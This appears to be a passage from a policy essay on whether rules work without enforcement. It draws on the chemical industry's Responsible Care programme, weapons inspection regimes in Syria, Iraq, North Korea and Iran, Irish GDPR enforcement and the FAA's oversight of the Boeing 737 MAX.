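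Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small: a member's score improved by 0.045 less per year, while the usual variation in yearly improvement (one standard deviation) was about 0.4. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that controlled for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox call the finding of slower improvement "weakly supported" and are more confident that the programme did not make members improve faster.

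Their comparison with the years before the programme is more persuasive. After 1990, non-members' yearly reductions in toxic releases increased by about 11 percentage points, while members' increased by about 2. This difference held in the stricter test. The industry as a whole cut its weighted releases by nearly half over the period, so the gap does not mean that members were generally getting worse.

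One possible reason is that Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it. This may have pushed those companies to cut pollution, making the programme's members look worse by comparison. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully at the start, or have already made the easiest cuts.

Another estimate, published in 2013, accounted more directly for companies choosing whether to join. It covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. The researchers predicted membership from facts that should have had no effect of their own on a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. They used only this predicted part of membership to estimate the programme's effect. Members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants did. Releases across the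 sample were falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated effect of membership was equivalent to losing between three and four years of that decline.

This is stronger evidence that the programme did harm. But nobody can fully rule out that companies that joined the association early differed in some way, such as their political influence, that also affected how much they polluted.

### Pollution went up, accidents went down

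The same researchers got a very different result for accidents, estimating in a companion paper that Responsible Care reduced them by more than two thirds at members' plants. The association was no better able to punish companies for poor safety than for pollution. But an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, kills its workers and brings lawsuits, whereas toxic releases within the legal limits mostly harm other people. Companies therefore had good reason to follow other members' advice on safety even if nobody checked, but much less reason to follow it on pollution.

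The accident result and the record of the convention on women's rights are both hard to reconcile with the strong form of the enforcement thesis, that an unenforced rule has no effect at all. The strong form can hold only if lawsuits, domestic courts and public anger count as enforcement, and under that definition it is very hard to find a rule that nobody enforces.

The evidence better supports the weak form, that more demanding rules need more enforcement. Responsible Care worked when its measures were largely in companies' own interest, but failed when companies had to spend money for the benefit of others. The record of human rights treaties also fits, since repressive governments would have to change the most to comply and face very little penalty if they don't. But Hoffman's team did not measure how demanding each treaty was, so its results test the weak form only indirectly.

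Both sets of evidence are also stronger for the claim that demanding rules tend to disappoint when they lack sanctions than for the claim that sanctions would have made those rules work. The treaty analysis has only two enforced treaties outside trade and finance, and Responsible Care never expelled a member. Neither body of research shows what happens when an institution adds a credible penalty and changes nothing else, which is what anyone designing a new rule wants to know.

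### Who should do the checking?

King and Lenox thought that an industry programme needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". An industry association is badly placed to provide them, because competition law limits how far companies can punish a competitor, and because its main concern is the industry's reputation, which it can protect with advertising as well as with cleaner plants. The fishers Ostrom described have no such alternative, because advertising cannot restore fish stocks.

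The chemical association began to require outside certification in 2002. The 2013 estimate does not show the effect of this requirement because its data end in 2001. An auditor who certifies a management system mainly confirms that a company has procedures for setting and reviewing its goals, so a company can pass with modest goals.

Even so, such limited audits may help. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also sets no limits on pollution, but companies must let outside auditors in to keep their certificates. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that certified American plants reduced their emissions more than other plants, after allowing for past emissions and compliance records. Audits may make it harder for companies to join only for the reputation, or the standard may attract better-run companies in ways the statistics did not capture.

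The American nuclear industry went further. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful. It had fewer members than the chemical association, and they competed less because governments regulated electricity prices. The institute also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Twice the institute gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered the plant to shut down.

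## Is inspection enough? Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

The American nuclear institute could pass a bad report to a federal commission with the power to shut a plant. Inspectors who look for forbidden weapons have no equally reliable body to enforce their findings. The nearest equivalent is the United Nations Security Council, which can order every country to impose sanctions and can authorise the use of force. Either decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it.

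Separate treaties deal with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three are binding and nearly every country has joined them, but they give inspectors very different powers.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Nobody | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Staff | Four, who handle paperwork | About 500 | About 2,500, including a few hundred inspectors |
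| Access | None | Declared military and industrial sites; any other site if a member demands a "challenge inspection" | Declared nuclear sites; other places in countries that accept an extra agreement |
| Who decides on a violation | No body of its own; members can complain to the Security Council | A council of 41 members and the conference of all members | A board of 35 countries |
| What can follow | Whatever the Security Council agrees | Loss of voting and other rights; referral to the UN | Loss of technical help and membership rights; referral to the Security Council |

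Inspectors can usually tell whether a country's declaration is correct by counting and measuring the items it lists. Telling whether the declaration is complete is much harder, because inspectors would have to show that there are no undeclared items anywhere in the country.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Members are supposed to report on their laboratories every year, but many do not, and the four staff in Geneva who collect the reports have no authority to check them. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had American support, but only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

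The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then expanded its own weapons programme soon after signing. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military microbiology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. The United States suspected an accident at the laboratory and asked for an explanation in 1980, but it had no right to send inspectors. Some American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind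 of the laboratory.

The failure was in attribution, since other governments had heard of the outbreak within months. Local doctors had quietly kept tissue samples and notes, and inspectors arriving in the first weeks could probably have determined the cause. Even then, a penalty was doubtful because the Soviet Union could have vetoed it.

Defectors revealed the scale of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders raised his account privately with Mikhail Gorbachev while also seeking Soviet agreement on German unification and arms cuts. In 1992 Russia promised to end the programme and to let British and American experts visit its laboratories. The experts never got into the military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. The US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme,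 which Russia denies.

By then members had begun to negotiate a protocol that would have created an inspectorate and required countries to declare relevant laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. After more than six years of talks, the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that inspections would not catch cheats but would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. That December the American delegation proposed to end the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference suspended its work for a year.

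Members returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group is due to send its recommendations to a review conference in 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group finished its August 2026 session with five negotiating days left, and its members still disagreed about export controls. Some wanted easier access to materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse sales that might help somebody make weapons.

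The August session settled almost all of the section on compliance and verification. But CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes the unfinished passages as a list of what verification discussions might cover. On that basis, even full agreement at the last session in December would give the treaty an agenda for more talks, not an inspectorate. Agreement was also uncertain. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events, some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might do better. CBW Events itself suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, an older treaty that bans the use of biological weapons.

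### Could inspectors police a laboratory?

The American objection in 2001 had some merit. The treaty allows peaceful research, so the same laboratory may be legal or illegal depending on what its staff intend. A small team also needs little space and can clear up before inspectors arrive.

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and ten of them do forbidden work. Inspectors flag eight of those ten, but also 2 per cent of the innocent ones, which is about 200 laboratories. Only about 4 per cent of the flagged laboratories are then guilty. No government would accept sanctions on that evidence. Inspectors would have to follow up every case with more intrusive visits, which the innocent laboratories would resent.

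Iraq provides the best evidence that inspectors can uncover a biological weapons programme. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors unusually wide access to the country. Iraq at first denied that it had ever made biological weapons. The inspectors compared its import records with the needs of its hospitals and found that it had bought far more of some laboratory supplies than it could explain. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to a production programme, and it disclosed much more the next month, after a senior official defected. However, these inspectors had years of access that Iraq would never have granted voluntarily.

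Inspectors would probably miss one small laboratory, but the Soviet programme, the worst known violation, needed large institutes, factories and tens of thousands of staff. Even if regular visits had not exposed it, they would have made it slower, more expensive and harder to hide. The case against the 2001 protocol is therefore weaker for large programmes than for small ones.

### Chemical weapons: what Syria declared and what it kept

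The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has had a major success. Eight members together declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. OPCW inspectors watched and measured as these stocks were destroyed, until the United States, the last of the eight, finished in July 2023. Inspectors also visit around 240 industrial plants in a normal year. Members may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries a reason to join, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban did.

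Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of 2012 by years. Nobody punished them. Other members asked for regular progress reports, and Western governments helped pay for Russia's destruction plants. The managerial school recommends this treatment for a country that intends to comply but is late, and it worked. However, the two countries had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, so the treaty may not have required much of them.

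Syria was a harder case. In August 2013 a nerve agent attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then helped arrange a deal in which Syria joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Within nine months, by June 2014, ships had carried most of it abroad for destruction and Syria had destroyed the rest at home, despite the civil war. A credible threat had achieved this after years of diplomacy had failed.

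By then new attacks had begun, many of them with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that Syria did not have to declare. OPCW investigators could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to say who. In 2015 all fifteen members of the Security Council voted to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify those responsible. Over the next two years the Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the armed group Islamic State for others. In October 2017 it found the government responsible for using the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun, where dozens of people had died that April.

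Russia rejected that finding, partly because the investigators had not visited the town, which they considered too dangerous. It vetoed an extension of their mandate in October and two more attempts to extend it in November, so the investigation closed. Detection and attribution had both worked in Syria until a veto stopped attribution. Russia and China had also vetoed sanctions over the earlier findings that February.

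The OPCW's members then gave their own organisation the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks. No country has a veto in the OPCW, so the change could pass in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. The team set up to do this work blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in its first report, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's right to vote. Members could now assign blame and take a formal decision against Syria without facing a veto, but suspension was the strongest penalty they could impose themselves, and a government fighting for its survival could easily ignore it.

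Some governments acted outside the treaty. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in April 2018. Reports of chemical attacks became rare afterwards. The strikes may have helped, but the Syrian government was also winning the war by then and had less use for the weapons.

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors could work with authorities who wanted them to find weapons. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that its staff and Syria's interim authorities had uncovered a cache of undeclared weapons, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Syrian authorities have since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014. In November the OPCW's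 head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

The 2014 inspectors had verified the destruction of everything on Syria's list, but they soon suspected that the list was incomplete. A special OPCW team spent years asking about the gaps. The treaty also allows a stronger measure, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site, and the OPCW's council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. No country has ever asked for one. Governments may fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that a rival will demand an inspection in return.

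### Iraq and the limits of checking what is declared

Inspectors had learned about incomplete declarations in Iraq more than twenty years earlier. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The IAEA checks that they are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and research, and these checks are known as safeguards. People often cite the IAEA as a model when they propose an international body for AI.

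Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre about twice a year during the 1980s. They counted the declared material and found it all there. After the 1991 war, inspectors with the Security Council's authority discovered a secret weapons programme that had cost billions of dollars and employed thousands of people. Some of the work had gone on at the same research centre, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and inspectors had never entered.

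Detection had failed mainly because governments had asked the IAEA to check that declared material stayed where it belonged. In practice, it rarely checked whether a country might have left something out. In 1997 its board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a country supplies much more information and lets inspectors visit other locations at short notice. More than 140 countries now have one in force. The protocol is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline to sign it or, like Iran, stop applying it.

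The reform did not prevent the opposite mistake. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, saying that it still had forbidden weapons. Shortly before, the IAEA had told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American-led search after the invasion found neither such a programme nor stocks of biological or chemical weapons. The inspections and sanctions of the 1990s had apparently worked. The failure in 2003 was in the decision to invade, because the invading governments relied on their own judgement of the evidence and did not wait for the inspectors to finish.

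### North Korea: caught early, not stopped

North Korea's case shows that detection may achieve little against a determined violator. North Korea let in IAEA inspectors in 1992. Within months their measurements contradicted its declaration, and American satellite photographs pointed to two sites that it had not declared. When the IAEA demanded access to them in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA's board found it in violation and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea still went on to carry out its first nuclear test more than thirteen years later.

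The Council asked North Korea to reconsider. China would not support sanctions, and the United States judged that an attack on the reactor could start a war that would devastate Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. In 1994 the United States offered fuel and two civilian reactors instead, and North Korea froze its known plutonium production, with IAEA inspectors monitoring the freeze. The freeze collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of having a second, secret programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the treaty.

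A country can leave the treaty with three months' notice, just as Canada could leave the Kyoto Protocol to avoid its penalty. The Security Council can still impose sanctions on a country that has left, but it did not impose them on North Korea until the country had tested a weapon in 2006. It tightened the sanctions considerably in 2016 and 2017, but by then North Korea had little reason to give up weapons it already had.

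Enforcement has since weakened. A panel of UN experts used to report on countries that broke the sanctions, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. At the time, Russia was breaking the sanctions itself by obtaining North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. Eleven governments now jointly publish reports on violations, but without the Security Council's authority.

The freeze supports the managerial school, since inducements held back one part of the programme for longer than any later sanction did. They did not stop the other part, which the deal gave inspectors no right to look for.

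### Iran: from close inspection to almost none

The IAEA's board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not stop enriching uranium (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits and close monitoring, and other countries lifted sanctions.

The negotiators also found a way round the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. The World Trade Organization's automatic adoption of rulings works in a similar way.

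Iran had no comparable protection if the other side broke its promises. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later. It stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have not seen its workshops for enrichment equipment since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

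The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully with an investigation into nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) explains that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the attack nine days later. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

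Until the attacks, inspectors had kept a close count of Iran's declared material. The IAEA put the most sensitive part, uranium enriched to 60 per cent, at 440.9 kilograms, and had directly verified all but 8 kilograms. It now cannot say how large that stock is or where it is. Commercial satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they cannot show what is inside.

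Iran's foreign ministry maintains that what the board calls non-compliance is a result of the American and Israeli strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The strikes cannot explain the finding of 12 June 2025, which came a day before the first bombs and concerned the previous six years. They more plausibly explain the loss of access since then. The IAEA's member states have passed resolutions condemning armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of international law, and a government under attack has an obvious motive not to tell foreigners where its remaining material is.

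The danger from damaged buildings only partly explains the lack of inspections. In the months before June 2026, inspectors entered only one of Iran's nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power station, although the IAEA confirms that ten others had escaped the 2025 attacks. Renewed American and Israeli strikes from 28 February 2026 account for some of this, since the IAEA itself stopped work when they began. The Associated Press reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) that in November Iran again told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but said it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed.

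The formal process continued with little effect. In a resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's board regretted that Iran had done nothing in twelve months to remedy its non-compliance. On 9 September it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. This was the first such report in twenty years, but sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). IAEA head Rafael Grossi went to the Council in October to ask for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had again visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

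Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism for getting round the veto in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned the next month, at least on paper. But a Security Council committee has to oversee them, and Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that China and Russia have blocked its work by refusing to accept that it is legitimate. In a Council debate on non-proliferation, China argued that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the matter. Making sanctions automatic can prevent a veto, but powerful countries can still decline to carry them out.

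Military force was the heaviest penalty anyone imposed on Iran. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been working, which no resolution had achieved. They also ended the inspections that would have shown whether Iran was building a weapon with what was left. Whether the attacks delayed an Iranian bomb or made one more likely depends largely on where the missing uranium is and what Iran's leaders now intend, and outsiders cannot verify either.

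### How power shields violators

A permanent member of the Council can veto any sanction against itself. In 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy with a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. OPCW laboratories confirmed what the substance was, and Britain blamed the Russian state. The Council could not punish Russia, so Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories that it linked to this attack and to the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia denies involvement. Because of such penalties, scientists know that they may be punished personally, but the penalties may have little effect on a scientist who never travels to Britain or keeps money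 there.

The veto also protects friends of the permanent members. Russia has used its veto to protect Syria, and North Korea has benefited from Russian and Chinese support. Iraq benefited in a similar way in the 1980s, when both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it. UN experts repeatedly confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and the Council condemned their use in 1986 but imposed no sanctions.

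Some powerful countries do not need a veto because the rules exempt them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the five permanent members of the Security Council to keep nuclear weapons in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they broke no treaty by acquiring theirs. In 2008, India won an exemption from rules that had barred most nuclear trade with it. Governments that face penalties under the treaty often point to this unequal treatment, which helps them present enforcement as politically motivated.

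There is a serious argument for letting the great powers veto the use of force, but the case for letting them veto fact-finding is much weaker. The founders of the United Nations wanted the great powers inside the organisation, and they thought that a vote to use force against one of them could start a world war. Removing the veto would not make it safe to punish a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. But it would have allowed the Council to go on investigating in Syria, where nobody was proposing to fight Russia.

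Inspectors' findings can still be useful when the Council is blocked. The European Union has imposed its own sanctions on Syrian officials and scientists over chemical weapons. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in 2023 over the Ghouta attack, but France's highest court cancelled it in 2025 because he had immunity as a serving head of state when it was issued. The judges issued a new warrant within days, since he had lost that immunity when he lost office.

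### When inspection is enough

Most countries have never needed inspection or enforcement to keep them from building these weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Probably very few members of the biological weapons treaty have ever run a weapons programme while belonging to it, even though nobody inspects them. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers saw little military use for the weapons. Many people also find biological weapons abhorrent, and an official who proposed building them would have to persuade scientists, soldiers and politicians who felt that way.

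Inspection without punishment may be enough where a government wants a weapon only if its neighbour has one. Under military rule, Argentina and Brazil ran rival nuclear programmes, partly in secret, and each worried about the other. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian government, they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' nuclear sites, and neither country built a bomb.

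Suppose each country scores 4 if neither arms, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm and 1 if only its neighbour does. Staying unarmed is then better if the chance that the neighbour is also unarmed is above 50 per cent. A government that puts this chance at 40 per cent will arm. Now suppose inspectors who would catch an armed neighbour three times out of four find nothing. The chance that the neighbour is unarmed rises to about 73 per cent, and the government no longer wants a bomb. Inspection alone would not work in the race between two AI developers described earlier, because each did better by skipping the test whatever its rival did. Nor could it have restrained North Korea, if its leaders wanted a bomb regardless of what their neighbours had.

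Some restraint that looks voluntary may also depend on threats. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that American sanctions against nuclear programmes seem to fail because researchers look at the cases in which the United States imposed them. After Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made such sanctions much more likely, countries that relied on American trade and aid mostly did not start weapons programmes, so those that did had less to lose. His account helps explain why later programmes appeared mainly in countries such as North Korea and Libya. It explains less about Sweden, which abandoned its plans for a bomb in the 1960s, before Congress passed those laws.

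## Are legal powers enough? Data protection, aircraft and chip exports

Weapons inspectors depend on governments that may refuse to act on their findings. A national regulator is in a stronger position because it can demand a company's records, fine the company and take it to court, and the company has no veto. Even so, three regulators with binding laws and heavy penalties have struggled to enforce those laws: Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices exports of advanced computer chips.

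### One regulator for most of the technology industry

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It limits what organisations may do with personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Every member state has its own data protection authority, so a company with customers across Europe could have faced more than two dozen investigations into the same conduct. To avoid this, the law created a "one-stop-shop", in which one authority leads each cross-border case. The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment, as IAPP's *EU lawmakers announce deal on cross-border GDPR enforcement procedures* explains. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection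 Commission leads most of the biggest cases.

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote.

In 2014 the Irish regulator had about 30 staff and a budget of less than €2 million. For 2020 it asked the Irish government for an extra €5.9 million and received €1.6 million. By 2023 it had about 200 staff and a budget of €26 million, roughly what Meta took in as revenue every two hours.

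Two complaints filed on the day the law took effect illustrate the delays. The Austrian campaign group noyb accused Google and Facebook of forcing users to accept the processing of their data. Google's Irish office did not yet take the relevant decisions, so the French authority handled the complaint about Google and fined the company €50 million within eight months. The complaint about Facebook went to Ireland, which announced its decision in January 2023, more than four and a half years after it was filed. Some of the difference arose because the Irish authority had to consult other countries' authorities, whereas the French one could decide alone.

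The other authorities also thought that Ireland was too lenient. Its draft would have fined Facebook at most €36 million in that case, but the board rejected its reading of the law and the final fine was €210 million. In 2021 the board's intervention had raised a fine on WhatsApp from a proposed €30–50 million to €225 million. The largest GDPR fine so far, according to the law firm CMS, is the €1.2 billion imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland had proposed no fine for this, and the final amount was only about 1 per cent of Meta's revenue for the previous year.

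Critics suspect that Ireland goes easy on companies that employ thousands of people there and pay much of its corporation tax. They also objected in 2025 when the government appointed a former head of public policy at Facebook Ireland as one of the regulator's three commissioners. The regulator has replied that it must investigate thoroughly for its decisions to survive in court. Its lenient drafts could reflect political caution or an honest disagreement about the law, and the outcomes alone can't show which.

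Ireland is now the strictest data protection authority in Europe by the size of its fines. It has imposed eight of the ten largest, and its total is almost four times that of second-placed France, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*. But companies have paid very little of this money. The figures below come from two articles titled *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026), one in The Irish Times and the other in Waterford News & Star.

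| Year | Fines imposed | Paid by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | More than €530 million | €125,000 |

Companies had therefore paid about €20 million out of €4.04 billion, or 0.5 per cent. This figure makes enforcement look weaker than it is. The Data Protection Commission explains that under Irish law a company does not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and that an appeal suspends collection. Most of the €4.04 billion is under appeal, and the companies may eventually have to pay it.

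Delay still makes a fine cheaper. If a company earns 5 per cent a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, paying €1.2 billion after five years costs it the equivalent of €940 million today. But court review protects companies from arbitrary regulators, so the remedy is probably faster courts rather than fewer appeals.

The regulator can also order a company to change its practices, and such orders have had some effect. Three months after the January 2023 decision, Meta changed its legal basis for using Europeans' data for advertising, having relied on the disputed one for almost five years.

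In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. Pingen's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (2026) reports that it sets common standards for which complaints authorities must accept. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to a year more for complex cases. The regulation came into force in January 2026, but Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* notes that it covers only cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027. It leaves the lead authority in charge, provides no extra staff and does not address appeals in national courts, which delay collection of most of the money.

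### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

A new airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the FAA certifies that its design meets safety rules. For decades the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. In 2009 Boeing joined a programme that let it choose which of its employees would act on the FAA's behalf, and it continued to pay and manage them. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing staff worked in the programme, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

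The 737 MAX was a new version of an old design, and Boeing developed it quickly to compete with Airbus. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly it without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time.

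The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and that an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, blames both Boeing and the FAA. Good Morning America reports that Boeing had not classified the MCAS software as critical to safety, so the FAA paid it less attention, and that this helped the company avoid extra pilot training. Boeing hid the software's existence from pilots, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737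 Max Crashes* (2020).

Boeing also withheld a test result from the FAA. Its safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within about four seconds if MCAS misfired. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the session. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure.

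More FAA staff might have asked better questions, but the agency also made poor use of the expertise it had. Its managers sometimes overruled their technical specialists, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China's regulator was the first to ground the MAX, and European regulators followed before the FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019.

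AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that one congressional investigator was struck that a demonstrably unsafe aircraft had complied with FAA regulations. If it did comply, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough, because the rules were also at fault.

The FAA kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months. It made Boeing redesign MCAS to compare two sensors, and it went back to issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX itself. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, gave the FAA a say over which of their employees could act for it, and allowed it to fine companies that pressured those employees. The FAA continued to delegate work to them. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA in 2024 found that the company had made interference with these employees less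 likely, but that managers could still retaliate against them.

A panel had already blown out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Federal investigators blamed Boeing and found the FAA's oversight ineffective. After the accident, the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. It also proposed a $3.1 million fine for a series of safety violations, but the production limit was a far heavier penalty. If an aircraft sells for $50 million, a limit that holds back one a month delays $600 million of sales in a year, almost 200 times the fine.

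The criminal case achieved less. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA, but most of that was compensation for airlines, and only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. The two sides then settled again, and a judge reluctantly dismissed the case in November 2025. Prosecutors had charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

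### Is aviation a failure of regulation?

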